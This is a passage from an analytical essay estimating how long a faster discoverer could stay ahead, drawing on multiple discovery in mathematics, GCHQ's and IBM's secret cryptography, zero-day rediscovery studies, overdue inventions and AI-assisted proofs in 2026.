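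Clancy therefore repeats the calculation with a 10 percent yearly chance of discovery for important ideas, and the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 percent. The 10 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. Increasing a yearly chance of 2 or 3 percent by 60 percent would only bring it to between 3 and 5 percent, although the chance for a protein with fifty times the usual number of submissions could be well above 10 percent.

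An average rate also understates the chance that a popular idea will be rediscovered and overstates the chance for an obscure one. Suppose that one idea in ten is popular and has a 21 percent chance per year of being found, while the other nine each have a 1 percent chance. The average is 3 percent, as in Clancy's first calculation. If every idea had a 3 percent chance, about 54 percent would still be unfound after twenty years. In this example about 74 percent would be, and almost none of those would be popular ideas.

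The sceptic has a good argument about famous problems. If everyone knows a result would be valuable, somebody else is probably close to it, so a faster mind that found it first could expect a fairly short lead at ordinary human rates of progress. The argument doesn't extend to ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Clancy thinks these are most at risk of being lost for a long time, because few people look for them and one person giving up can make a large difference.

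### Whether the rate stays constant

Clancy's calculation assumes that an idea is no easier to find in its twentieth year than in its first. Economists often make the same assumption about patent races.

Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan applied a model of this kind to mathematical proofs. In the model, researchers work in isolation, each with a constant chance of proving a theorem. After the first proof, news takes some time to spread, and anyone who proves the theorem during that time shares the credit. If other researchers would produce proofs at an average rate of *r* per year, and the news takes *u* years to spread, the chance of shared credit is 1 − e^(−*ru*). Regan estimated *r* from five famous problems, which had stood open for about 25 years on average. Allowing a year for the news to spread, he got a chance of about 4 percent.

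Lipton was still puzzled, because shared proofs seemed more common than that among the big results he knew. Selection may explain some of this, since shared proofs are memorable and two people had solved each of the five problems Regan used. But several readers blamed the assumption of a constant rate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers commented that problems go from apparently hopeless to reasonable when other results improve the available tools. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, which became much easier after Richard Hamilton's work, even though only one person went on to prove it.

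If ties were more common than Regan's 4 percent, that would be some evidence for shorter leads, because a long lead is less likely when everyone has the same new tool than when the search is slow and steady.

New tools do not always bring quick results, however. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* describes three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic objects called Moufang loops. All three appeared around 2003 and depended on a classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987, some sixteen years earlier.

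Some tools may even make simultaneous discoveries rarer. The same paper suggests that when a method is long and difficult, few people can use it, and they tend to coordinate. A 1998 doctoral dissertation used such a method to settle a graph theory conjecture from 1977. The chance of someone else settling it that year was apparently very small.

The rate can also fall because researchers lose interest and move to other questions. An idea that several people might have found in one decade may attract nobody in the next. So the constant rate is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else about a problem, but it could be wrong by a large factor for any particular problem.

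### Research communities cut off from each other

Wars and political divisions have sometimes kept scientists from reading each other's work for years, which removes much of the effect of publication. Clancy discusses two cases.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, which split science into two camps, the Allies and Germany with its partners. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped until well after the war. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent.

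Iaria and colleagues tested whether the two camps kept doing the same research by translating the titles of scientific papers into English and measuring how similar their topics were. For each paper, they found the five most similar titles from its own country, from other countries on its side, and from the enemy. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from Germany and its partners as to its closest American matches. During the war, the enemy papers became less similar every year. This decline stopped once journals were circulating again, but the two sides did not fully converge.

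The two camps turned to different questions, which would have left fewer people on each side in a position to rediscover what the other had found. If the state of knowledge had settled what scientists would work on next, the camps should have stayed closer together. But titles show only what papers were about, and isolation may not have caused all of the divergence, because the war also gave each side its own practical problems.

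The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, who studied how the Soviet collapse affected American mathematicians, describe whole areas in which one side was far ahead. Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold solved one of the problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and founded a new branch of topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. After the collapse, they cited Soviet papers far more often. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years and that nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

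The total number of American mathematics papers, and the number of citations they received, changed little after the Soviet mathematics arrived. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may have reached the United States anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently.

Researchers on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain sometimes made the same discovery independently. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a theorem that became the basis for studying which problems computers can solve efficiently, and Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found a roughly equivalent result at about the same time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* also mentions a basic theorem about flows through networks, which two Americans reported in 1954 and Anton Kotzig proved in a restricted form in Bratislava in 1956. Both results were central to subjects that were growing quickly on both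 sides, so they fit the idea that independent discoveries come closer together when a problem is popular.

A few examples cannot show what share of the important results were also found elsewhere. Clancy proposes taking the hundred most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the outside world and checking how many contain results that mathematicians elsewhere also found. A result like Levin's theorem would count as a match, but the work that Diaconis had needed for twenty years apparently would not.

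## How long have secret discoveries stayed ahead of public ones?

Secret discoveries are a better test of how long a lead lasts than published ones, because publication makes rivals stop looking. If the finder later reveals what they knew and when, we can compare that date with the date of the public discovery.

Cryptography has some of the best-documented cases, because cryptographers have a reason to keep quiet. James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and had kept a discovery secret himself. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he remarks that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptographers get the most from their work when possible adversaries know the least about it.

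### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send an encrypted message had to share a secret key with the recipient beforehand. Armed forces with large networks needed huge numbers of keys, which were hard to distribute. Everyone, including Ellis, assumed that secure messages were impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient knew what it was and could subtract it.

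In January 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible for ordinary encrypted messages. His proof used three enormous tables and assumed that an interceptor might have all three. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result openly. The sender uses the second table to combine that result with the message. The recipient then recovers the message from the third table, which requires the secret number. Nobody could have built such large tables, so GCHQ needed a calculation to replace them.

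In *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008), Clifford Cocks recalls that GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers looked for a practical method of public key encryption from 1970 to 1973 without success. Cocks then joined the agency and worked out a method overnight, within six weeks of starting. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried.

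In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send out the product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can recover the message, but working them out from *N* takes far too long if they are large enough.

Two months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), and by the autumn he had a simpler one. In the simpler method, both parties know a number *x* and do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by another known number. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *xᵃ*, while the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *xᵇ*. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with *xᵃᵇ*, which they can use as a key.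 An interceptor who has seen only *xᵃ* and *xᵇ* cannot easily calculate it.

Academics then rediscovered all of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published the simpler method Williamson had already found. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm. It differs from Cocks's method mainly in that the recipient chooses the power to which the sender raises the message, and Ellis calls the differences superficial.

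| Result | Found at GCHQ | Public paper | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA, or Cocks's version of it | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 years |

The true leads were slightly shorter, because the academics must have had their results before their papers appeared. The length of the third lead also depends on counting from when Williamson thought of his method. He didn't write it up until August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper came out.

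The two groups also found the practical methods in opposite orders. GCHQ had Cocks's version of RSA before Williamson's version of Diffie–Hellman, while public researchers found Diffie–Hellman first. So at least in this case, the order of two closely related discoveries was not inevitable.

The academics seem to have worked independently. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie was willing to accept GCHQ's claim of parallel invention. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls the public disclosures "coincidental and inadvertent".

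Bomgardner also describes how badly Ellis underestimated his rivals' progress. In July 1976, after seeing Diffie and Hellman's first paper, Ellis wrote in a classified report that they had little idea how to make their scheme work. They found a way about a month later. That October an NSA official wrote a damage assessment titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

### Why GCHQ made little use of its lead

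GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the discovery, studied how to build the equipment and debated whether to apply for a patent. But it decided not to put the methods into use, and Cocks still thinks this was correct. Ellis had been looking for a cheaper way to distribute keys, and in the 1970s public-key encryption would have needed special hardware that was slow and expensive. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) also blames the high cost of processing. The internet later made the technique essential, because people who had never met needed to exchange payments and private messages.

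Besides cost, doubts about security may have been part of the explanation. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He thought special hardware could quite easily reach the speed of a telegraph, and that GCHQ could build a system with existing technology. But he worried that nobody had proved the method secure. He had come to doubt "the whole theory of non-secret encryption", and gave this as one reason for taking so long to write the paper.

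Authentication, which means checking that a message comes from its claimed sender, was a further problem. GCHQ had been ahead of Diffie and Hellman for six years, but by Cocks's account, Ellis learned of a solution to this problem from their first paper.

Schneier (1998) is harsher in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, arguing that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. He thinks an army has little need for public-key cryptography because it can send keys down the chain of command and its soldiers rarely need to write securely to strangers. He is probably right that this made the discovery look less important than it was. But he also says the British didn't see it as a solution to the problem of managing keys, which is hard to believe because Ellis and Cocks both say the research began with that problem. His claim that GCHQ didn't think of digital signatures,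 which prove who wrote a message, is more convincing.

Cocks admits he did not foresee how technology would develop, but even if he had, GCHQ's lead would probably have been too short. He dates the first experimental hardware to about 1980 and the first commercial products to about 1985, roughly eight years after the RSA paper. A government willing to pay more could presumably have had equipment sooner, but it would have needed to move quickly to gain anything before April 1977. The academics didn't have practical products in 1977 either, but by publishing, they set many other people to work on the subject while computers became cheaper.

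### A secret that lasted about fifteen years

The other well-documented case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how the differences between pairs of messages change during encryption. The people who secretly knew the technique had a longer lead, and they used their knowledge immediately.

In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's lookup tables, known as S-boxes, partly to defeat it. The team published the cipher in full but, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the reasons for its design because it judged that publishing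 them would reveal the technique and weaken America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

Outside researchers did not catch up until the late 1980s. Coppersmith finds some of the ideas in a 1988 paper by Bert den Boer, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work that same year. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir followed with several papers soon afterwards. The lead was about fourteen years if it ended when Biham and Shamir started work, and sixteen if it ended when the method was published. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, say that IBM's team kept the secret for eighteen years, but this includes a couple of years after other people already had the method.

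IBM's precautions worked well. Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher needed well over a hundred trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key, so it was not a practical threat. They found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. The attack also worked against versions of several other ciphers, including Lucifer, the earlier IBM design on which DES was based. For about 15 years, DES users were protected against an attack that most cryptographers had never heard of. The NSA may also have used the technique to read other countries' messages, but Coppersmith and Biham and Shamir write about DES and do not discuss this.

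It is less clear whether IBM or the NSA discovered the technique first. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that IBM had designed the cipher and that the NSA had only "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. It also reported IBM's explanation that sensitive information had emerged while the NSA was testing the cipher, and that the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss it. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped to evaluate DES, said instead that the NSA had to change the S-boxes to make them strong enough, though he added that the notes from different evaluation teams did not always agree. If the NSA knew the technique before 1974, its lead over the public was longer than IBM's.

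This lead is surprising because outsiders had so much information. They had the complete cipher, including the S-boxes that IBM had designed to resist the attack. They also knew that IBM was withholding something, and complained about it at a workshop in September 1977. Many suspected a hidden weakness. Yet Biham and Shamir report that, despite an extensive literature on DES, nobody had published a shortcut that cut the work of trying every key by more than half.

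One likely reason is that few people were available to do the work. George recalled that the NSA had almost a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise in 1972, and credited DES with encouraging a community to grow outside it. This can't be the full explanation, since the same small community needed only three or four years to catch up with Cocks. Diffie and Hellman were working on a problem that growing computer networks had made obvious, whereas outsiders could not be sure the attack on DES existed. That may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to be sure.

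### Which secrets we hear about

These cases may not be typical, since we know about them only because the holders came forward. IBM's team disclosed its work after Biham and Shamir had published. Ellis says that cryptographers are normally allowed to reveal a secret only once it is clear that keeping it has no further benefit. GCHQ waited until 1997, when Cocks was about to give a public talk and the agency expected awkward questions. A discovery that nobody outside has repeated would probably still be secret, so the longest leads may be missing from the known cases.

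The known cases could also overstate the typical lead, because an agency has more reason to disclose a discovery it made years before everyone else than one it made two weeks before. Both leads here are also measured against public research. If Soviet cryptographers had made the same discoveries and kept them secret, the lead over the nearest rival was shorter, or there was none.

### Software flaws that nobody has disclosed

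A larger and less selective set of secrets comes from computer security. A *zero-day vulnerability* is a software flaw unknown to the public, including the software's developer. Governments and private groups collect these flaws to break into other people's computers, and they lose much of the advantage a flaw gives them when someone else finds and reports it. The studies below cover the years up to 2017, before AI systems were seriously searching for flaws, so they describe how fast humans with conventional tools found flaws that others were keeping secret.

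In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's study of 207 software flaws. The flaws came from a private research group, which the study calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a government agency. BUSBY had collected them between 2002 and 2016, nearly all through its own research. Many were still secret when the study ended, so nobody knew how long they would last. Ablon and Bogart therefore used a method from medical statistics that estimates survival times when some patients are still alive.

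*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that a software flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter were still secret after 9.53 years. These figures imply that about 17 percent of the remaining secret flaws became public each year at first, and about 13 percent each year later on. We would expect the rate to fall if some flaws are easy to find and become public early, leaving the harder ones.

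Ablon also gives a "collision rate", the share of flaws that someone else independently found and disclosed in a given period. It was 0.87 percent over 90 days, 5.7 percent over a year and 40 percent over the full fourteen years. The yearly figure became the best known, but it is hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years, because if each flaw had a constant 5.7 percent chance per year of becoming public, the average would be about 17 years.

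The way Ablon and Bogart calculated the rate probably explains part of the difference. They divided the fourteen years into intervals, checked at the end of each one what share of BUSBY's stock others had disclosed, and took the median. The stock included flaws that BUSBY had found shortly before the check, which others had hardly had time to find. Flaws can also become public without a rival finding them, for example if the group gives one away. The survival times are therefore a better guide to how long such a secret lasts than the 5.7 percent.

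### Why another study found higher rates

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library of encryption software, and counted how many two or more parties had reported separately. The overall rate was 12.7 percent, above earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

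These figures correct an earlier result, reported in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, that others found 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. After critics looked at the data, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome duplicates were not rediscoveries. Google's automatic testing system had generated some of them, and others were repeated reports from the same person. They also withdrew a suggestion that their rates applied to the flaws held by the NSA, since nobody outside the agency knows what those are like.

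The two studies measured different things, so the corrected figures don't show that flaws are rediscovered about twice as fast as RAND thought. RAND followed flaws that their owner was trying to keep secret. Herr and colleagues studied flaws already reported to the developer, who would then try to fix them. Few people will find a flaw again once it is fixed, so the 12.7 percent is the share of flaws that a second party found in what was often a short time. If the typical flaw had been open to rediscovery for three months, for example, the same rate continued for a year would come to about 42 percent.

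For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. It looks as if several people turned to the same part of the software at once, rather than searching slowly and steadily. The most famous example is the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which went unreported for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company both found it within a few days of each other.

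The searchers also differed. Browsers and phones attract many researchers, and companies often pay them for each flaw they report. Herr and colleagues also counted flaws found by Google's automatic testing, but only when somebody else had found the same flaw. BUSBY's flaws came from the products of 64 companies and other developers, and some of those products presumably got much less attention. An intelligence agency may also be able to use flaws that less skilled groups would ignore, so it may not look for the same ones.

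### What counts as a rival

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that RAND measured how long it took for a flaw to become public, while governments mostly worry about an adversary who finds the flaw and keeps quiet about it. RAND's method would miss that adversary completely. If such adversaries were common, BUSBY's real leads were shorter than the survival times. Clary adds that the leads could instead have been longer, because American and foreign agencies may look for flaws in very different places and seldom find the same ones. Ablon agrees that the ideal study would compare several private collections, but their owners have little reason to allow it.

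A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked some of the NSA's hacking tools, which exploited five serious software flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, attackers had already been using one of the five before the leak, and the software's developer had fixed it. That gives a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, which they advise readers to treat sceptically because nobody knows how much of the NSA's collection the leak contained. The leak also ended the NSA's lead on the other four without anyone rediscovering them. RAND's rate of independent discovery leaves out this kind of loss, because theft is a form of copying.

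Software flaws also differ from scientific discoveries in ways that affect the rates. A flaw disappears when someone rewrites the code, whereas a scientific result stays there for others to find. More importantly, two teams may rarely find the same flaw because there are so many. Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws at random in the same program. If the program has 1,000 flaws, the second team will on average have found about 2 percent of the first team's. If it has only 100, the overlap will be about 20 percent. Ablon similarly says that low collision rates could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find.

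The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to report a flaw, since fixing one flaw in 1,000 does little to keep an attacker out. It also means that, as estimates of scientific leads, RAND's survival times may be too long for famous problems, where everyone is looking for the same answer. But they could be too short for a theory that nobody else has thought to look for, because BUSBY's rivals at least knew that the software had flaws.

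## How much earlier could discoveries have been made?

Clifford Cocks worked out GCHQ's first practical method of public-key encryption in one night in 1973, using number theory that was about two hundred years old. In principle, someone could have thought of it in the eighteenth century. But the method raises very large numbers to very large powers, which nobody could do in a reasonable time before electronic computers, so even a much faster mind could have produced a usable system only a few decades earlier than Cocks did.

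The *earliest feasible date* of a discovery is the first date at which all the knowledge, tools and materials needed for it existed. No mind can make the discovery before then, so a faster mind could gain at most the time between that date and the date on which humans would have made the discovery. A faster mind may be able to bring the earliest feasible date forward if only knowledge is missing, but not if a metal or a measurement is missing.

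The size of these gaps also determines how many discoveries are possible but not yet made at any moment. Suppose that humans make 100 important discoveries a year, and that the average discovery was possible for twenty years before someone made it. Then about 2,000 of the important discoveries that humans will eventually make are already possible today. If the average gap were six months, there would be only about 50.

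### How to estimate the date

To estimate the earliest feasible date for an invention, a historian has to list everything it needed, find out when each item became available, and take the latest of those dates. The list must include manufacturing processes as well as materials, and an item counts as available only once it was good enough to make something people could use.

Overlooking a small part of an invention can make an estimate of its earliest possible date wrong by centuries. Karl von Drais's running machine of 1817, the ancestor of the bicycle, reportedly had brass bearings, a much newer technology than its wooden frame and iron-tyred wooden wheels. Without the bearings, it may have had too much friction to be worth riding. Someone who overlooked them might conclude that a Roman carpenter could have built the machine.

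The case that an invention could not have come much earlier is strongest when people badly wanted it, tried to build it with what they had, and fell short by an amount we can measure. For example, the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer of 1944, worked but was slow. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945 with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, multiplied about 2,000 times faster. Nobody could have built ENIAC before the vacuum-tube amplifier appeared in 1907, so it could have come at most 38 years earlier, and less than that if the early tubes were too unreliable.

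The best evidence that something could have been made earlier is a working version built with the materials of that time. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished building Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator designed in the first half of the nineteenth century. The museum followed his drawings and kept to tolerances that his contemporaries could have achieved, and the machine worked. Many people had assumed that Victorian engineers could not have made it.

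The Babbage case shows that people can wrongly conclude that something was impossible because nobody managed it. More often, hindsight makes a discovery seem possible earlier than it was. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. By one estimate, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, yet people sometimes infer from Hero's device that the Romans could have had steam power. Hindsight also hides how much searching an inventor had to do. Before someone tried it, it was far from obvious that a rider could balance on two wheels set one behind the other.

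Like the compilers of multiples, writers on overdue inventions tend to collect striking cases, so we can't tell from their lists how long a typical invention waited. A decade between a new component and a product that uses it isn't very surprising, since news has to spread, someone has to find the money, and prototypes fail.

### The bicycle and the cotton gin

Riders of Drais's machine pushed themselves along with their feet. According to IEEE Spectrum, Drais covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. Yet pedals came into general use only in the 1860s. 99% Invisible's *The Safety Bicycle* describes the stiff-tyred "boneshakers" of that period, which most people regarded as novelties or toys for daredevils. The safety bicycle, with a chain driving the back wheel, arrived in 1885.

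Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, collected possible explanations for the bicycle's delay, several of which concern materials. Manufacturers needed cheap steel and hollow tubes for a light frame, wire spokes for light wheels, and vulcanised rubber, which dates from 1839, for tyres. Inflatable tyres came only in the late 1880s, so on this evidence the comfortable modern bicycle was hardly late.

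A wooden machine with iron-rimmed wheels could have had pedals, or treadles and levers, in 1817, so a lack of suitable materials doesn't explain why pedals took so long. IEEE Spectrum's article attributes the limited success of Drais's design to its weight and the shortage of hard roads, but calls it puzzling that better propulsion took decades in an age that produced locomotives and steamships. Weak demand probably explains much of the delay. Because the machine was a heavy toy and the roads were muddy, few people had a reason to improve it, and without improvements it stayed a toy.

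The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from the seeds, looks even more overdue. For many centuries people in India had used gins that squeezed the seeds out between two rollers. These worked much less well on the short-fibred cotton grown in the interior of the American South, because its fibres cling to the seed. In 1794 Eli Whitney patented a machine in which wire teeth on a turning cylinder pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. Wool workers had used wire-toothed combs since the Middle Ages, and nothing else in the machine was new or required any science.

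The cotton gin seems to have come late because there was little demand for it earlier. Until British inventors mechanised spinning, from the 1760s onwards, spinners could not have used much more cotton, and American planters grew little of the short-fibred kind for sale. The gin could have been built several centuries before Whitney, but it would have been valuable for perhaps only the last decade or two of that time. An inventor who built one in 1500 would have gained very little. When demand is missing, the gap between when an invention becomes possible and when it is made overstates the lead that a faster mind could use.

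### An idea that came before its materials

In 1926, Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor in which an electric field controls the current through a thin film of copper sulphide. Most transistors today work in roughly the same way, but *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* points out that the materials of his day were almost certainly not good enough to make it work.

Lilienfeld lacked a theory of how semiconductors conduct electricity, which the physicist Alan Wilson did not explain until 1931. He also lacked pure crystals. Work on radar in the Second World War gave researchers much purer germanium and silicon, but Bell Labs still couldn't make the field-effect design work in 1945, because electrons trapped at the surface of the crystal blocked the field. The transistor that Bell Labs demonstrated in 1947 worked on a different principle. Its engineers built a practical version of Lilienfeld's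 idea only in 1959, after they learned to protect the surface of silicon with a layer of oxide.

A much faster mind might have worked out Wilson's theory in 1926, and perhaps predicted the problem at the semiconductor's surface. Somebody would still have had to purify the germanium, grow crystals, measure them and try again. Hardly anyone had a reason to make very pure germanium before the war, so this laboratory work might have taken less than twenty-one years if people had known the goal. It would still have taken years, and Lilienfeld's patent did nothing to shorten it.

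### What AI has shown in mathematics

Mathematics has few such constraints, because it requires earlier theorems and sometimes computers, but not physical materials such as crystals. Until 2026 it was hard to tell whether a famous problem had stayed open because essential theory was missing or because nobody had combined the existing results. AI has now solved enough of these problems to provide some evidence.

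The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) are closely linked to how often prime numbers occur. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, except for some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On November 20th, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

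The proof came 167 years after Riemann posed the hypothesis, but it appears to use much more recent mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on a first look the proof appears to draw on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and other areas of mathematics that Robert Langlands proposed in 1967. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If any proof needs this mathematics, Riemann's contemporaries could not have found one.

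The earliest feasible date may be earlier than it now looks, because someone may find a simpler proof. Two mathematicians proved the prime number theorem in 1896 using complex analysis, but the elementary proofs that Selberg and Erdős published in 1949 showed that complex analysis wasn't necessary. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had shortened Alpöge's proof to about 76,000 lines by November 25th. But they kept the same argument, so their version doesn't show that the result can be proved without the modern theory.

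It is clearer that humans were not about to assemble the pieces themselves. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, saying in March that he was "pretty sure" the Riemann hypothesis needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Later in the year, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as writing that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before the announcement.

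Alpöge and Claude found the proof, so it was possible by 2026. If those forecasts were about right for everyone else, it was possible at least nine to 24 years before others would have found it. Tao's date already allowed for AI assistance, so humans working alone would presumably have taken longer.

Mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting relied partly on file names. Alpöge's proof might also draw on more fields simply because it is long. Still, the numbers fit Tao's second possibility,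 a new connection between existing areas, and few humans know enough about a dozen fields to look for one.

Three facts complicate this picture:

- **Few people were trying.** Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, reported in May that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis. Its age therefore exaggerates how much human effort had failed.
- **Some of the knowledge may have been new.** In October AI had already proved a weaker statement, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). If Alpöge borrowed from that proof, part of what he used was only weeks old, though AI had produced that part too.
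- **A human may have been close.** Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and another mathematician posted it hours after Alpöge's announcement. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it the same day. If Masullo can repair it soon, the gap was much shorter than the forecasts imply.

Alpöge's contribution also mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required an expert to guide the AI. Claude therefore seems not to have done it alone, but this doesn't affect the gap, which depends on whether the necessary mathematics already existed.

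In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured an answer. A model built by OpenAI, another AI company, disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". So part of those eighty years went into developing that mathematics, but by then humans had it and hadn't used it to disprove the conjecture.

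In other cases the gap was short. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations for a moving fluid allow its speed to become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster showed, with considerable help from AI, that this can happen in several such equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already obtained such solutions with a rougher force, in work posted in 2024. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes the new result as a further development of their approach, which was then only about two years old.

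These examples are all successes, and AI may have solved only the problems for which existing knowledge happened to be enough. Yudkowsky answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test more often than any other problem. This is a good answer for that one problem, but it doesn't show what share of the remaining open problems can be solved with existing knowledge.

### Old flaws in tested software

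The earliest feasible date is easier to estimate for a software flaw. The flaw exists from the day someone writes the code, and anyone who can read the code and knows about that kind of mistake could find it.

Bruce Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, found serious flaws in some of the most heavily tested software projects, including flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. Developers had run *fuzzers*, which feed a program random inputs, on these projects for millions of hours of computer time. The model instead read the code as a human researcher would, for example by looking at past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody had corrected.

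Several of Schneier's readers were unimpressed. One complained that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws it reported, and doubted that one of those three was exploitable. Another said that Ghostscript, a program for handling printed documents, was so old and untidy that any tool would find flaws in it. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, argued that the model was only finding new examples of known kinds of flaw.

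These are fair objections to calling the model brilliant. But if the flaws were of familiar kinds and fairly easy to find, that strengthens the case that there was room for a faster searcher. Humans had the code and the knowledge for decades, and lacked only the time or patience to read it all. (Some intelligence agency may have found a few of these flaws long ago and kept quiet, in which case the gap was shorter than it looks.)

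### Where thinking has to wait

None of these discoveries had to wait for a new instrument or a long experiment. In much of science, though, people make discoveries almost as soon as the instruments allow. A Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lippershey, applied for a patent on the telescope in October 1608. By January 1610 Galileo had seen the moons of Jupiter, and Simon Marius claimed to have seen them at about the same time. New prerequisites produce near ties like this one, which leave little room for anyone to make the discovery much earlier. No amount of thought could have revealed those moons before there were telescopes, so even an infinitely fast astronomer could have beaten Galileo by only about fifteen months.

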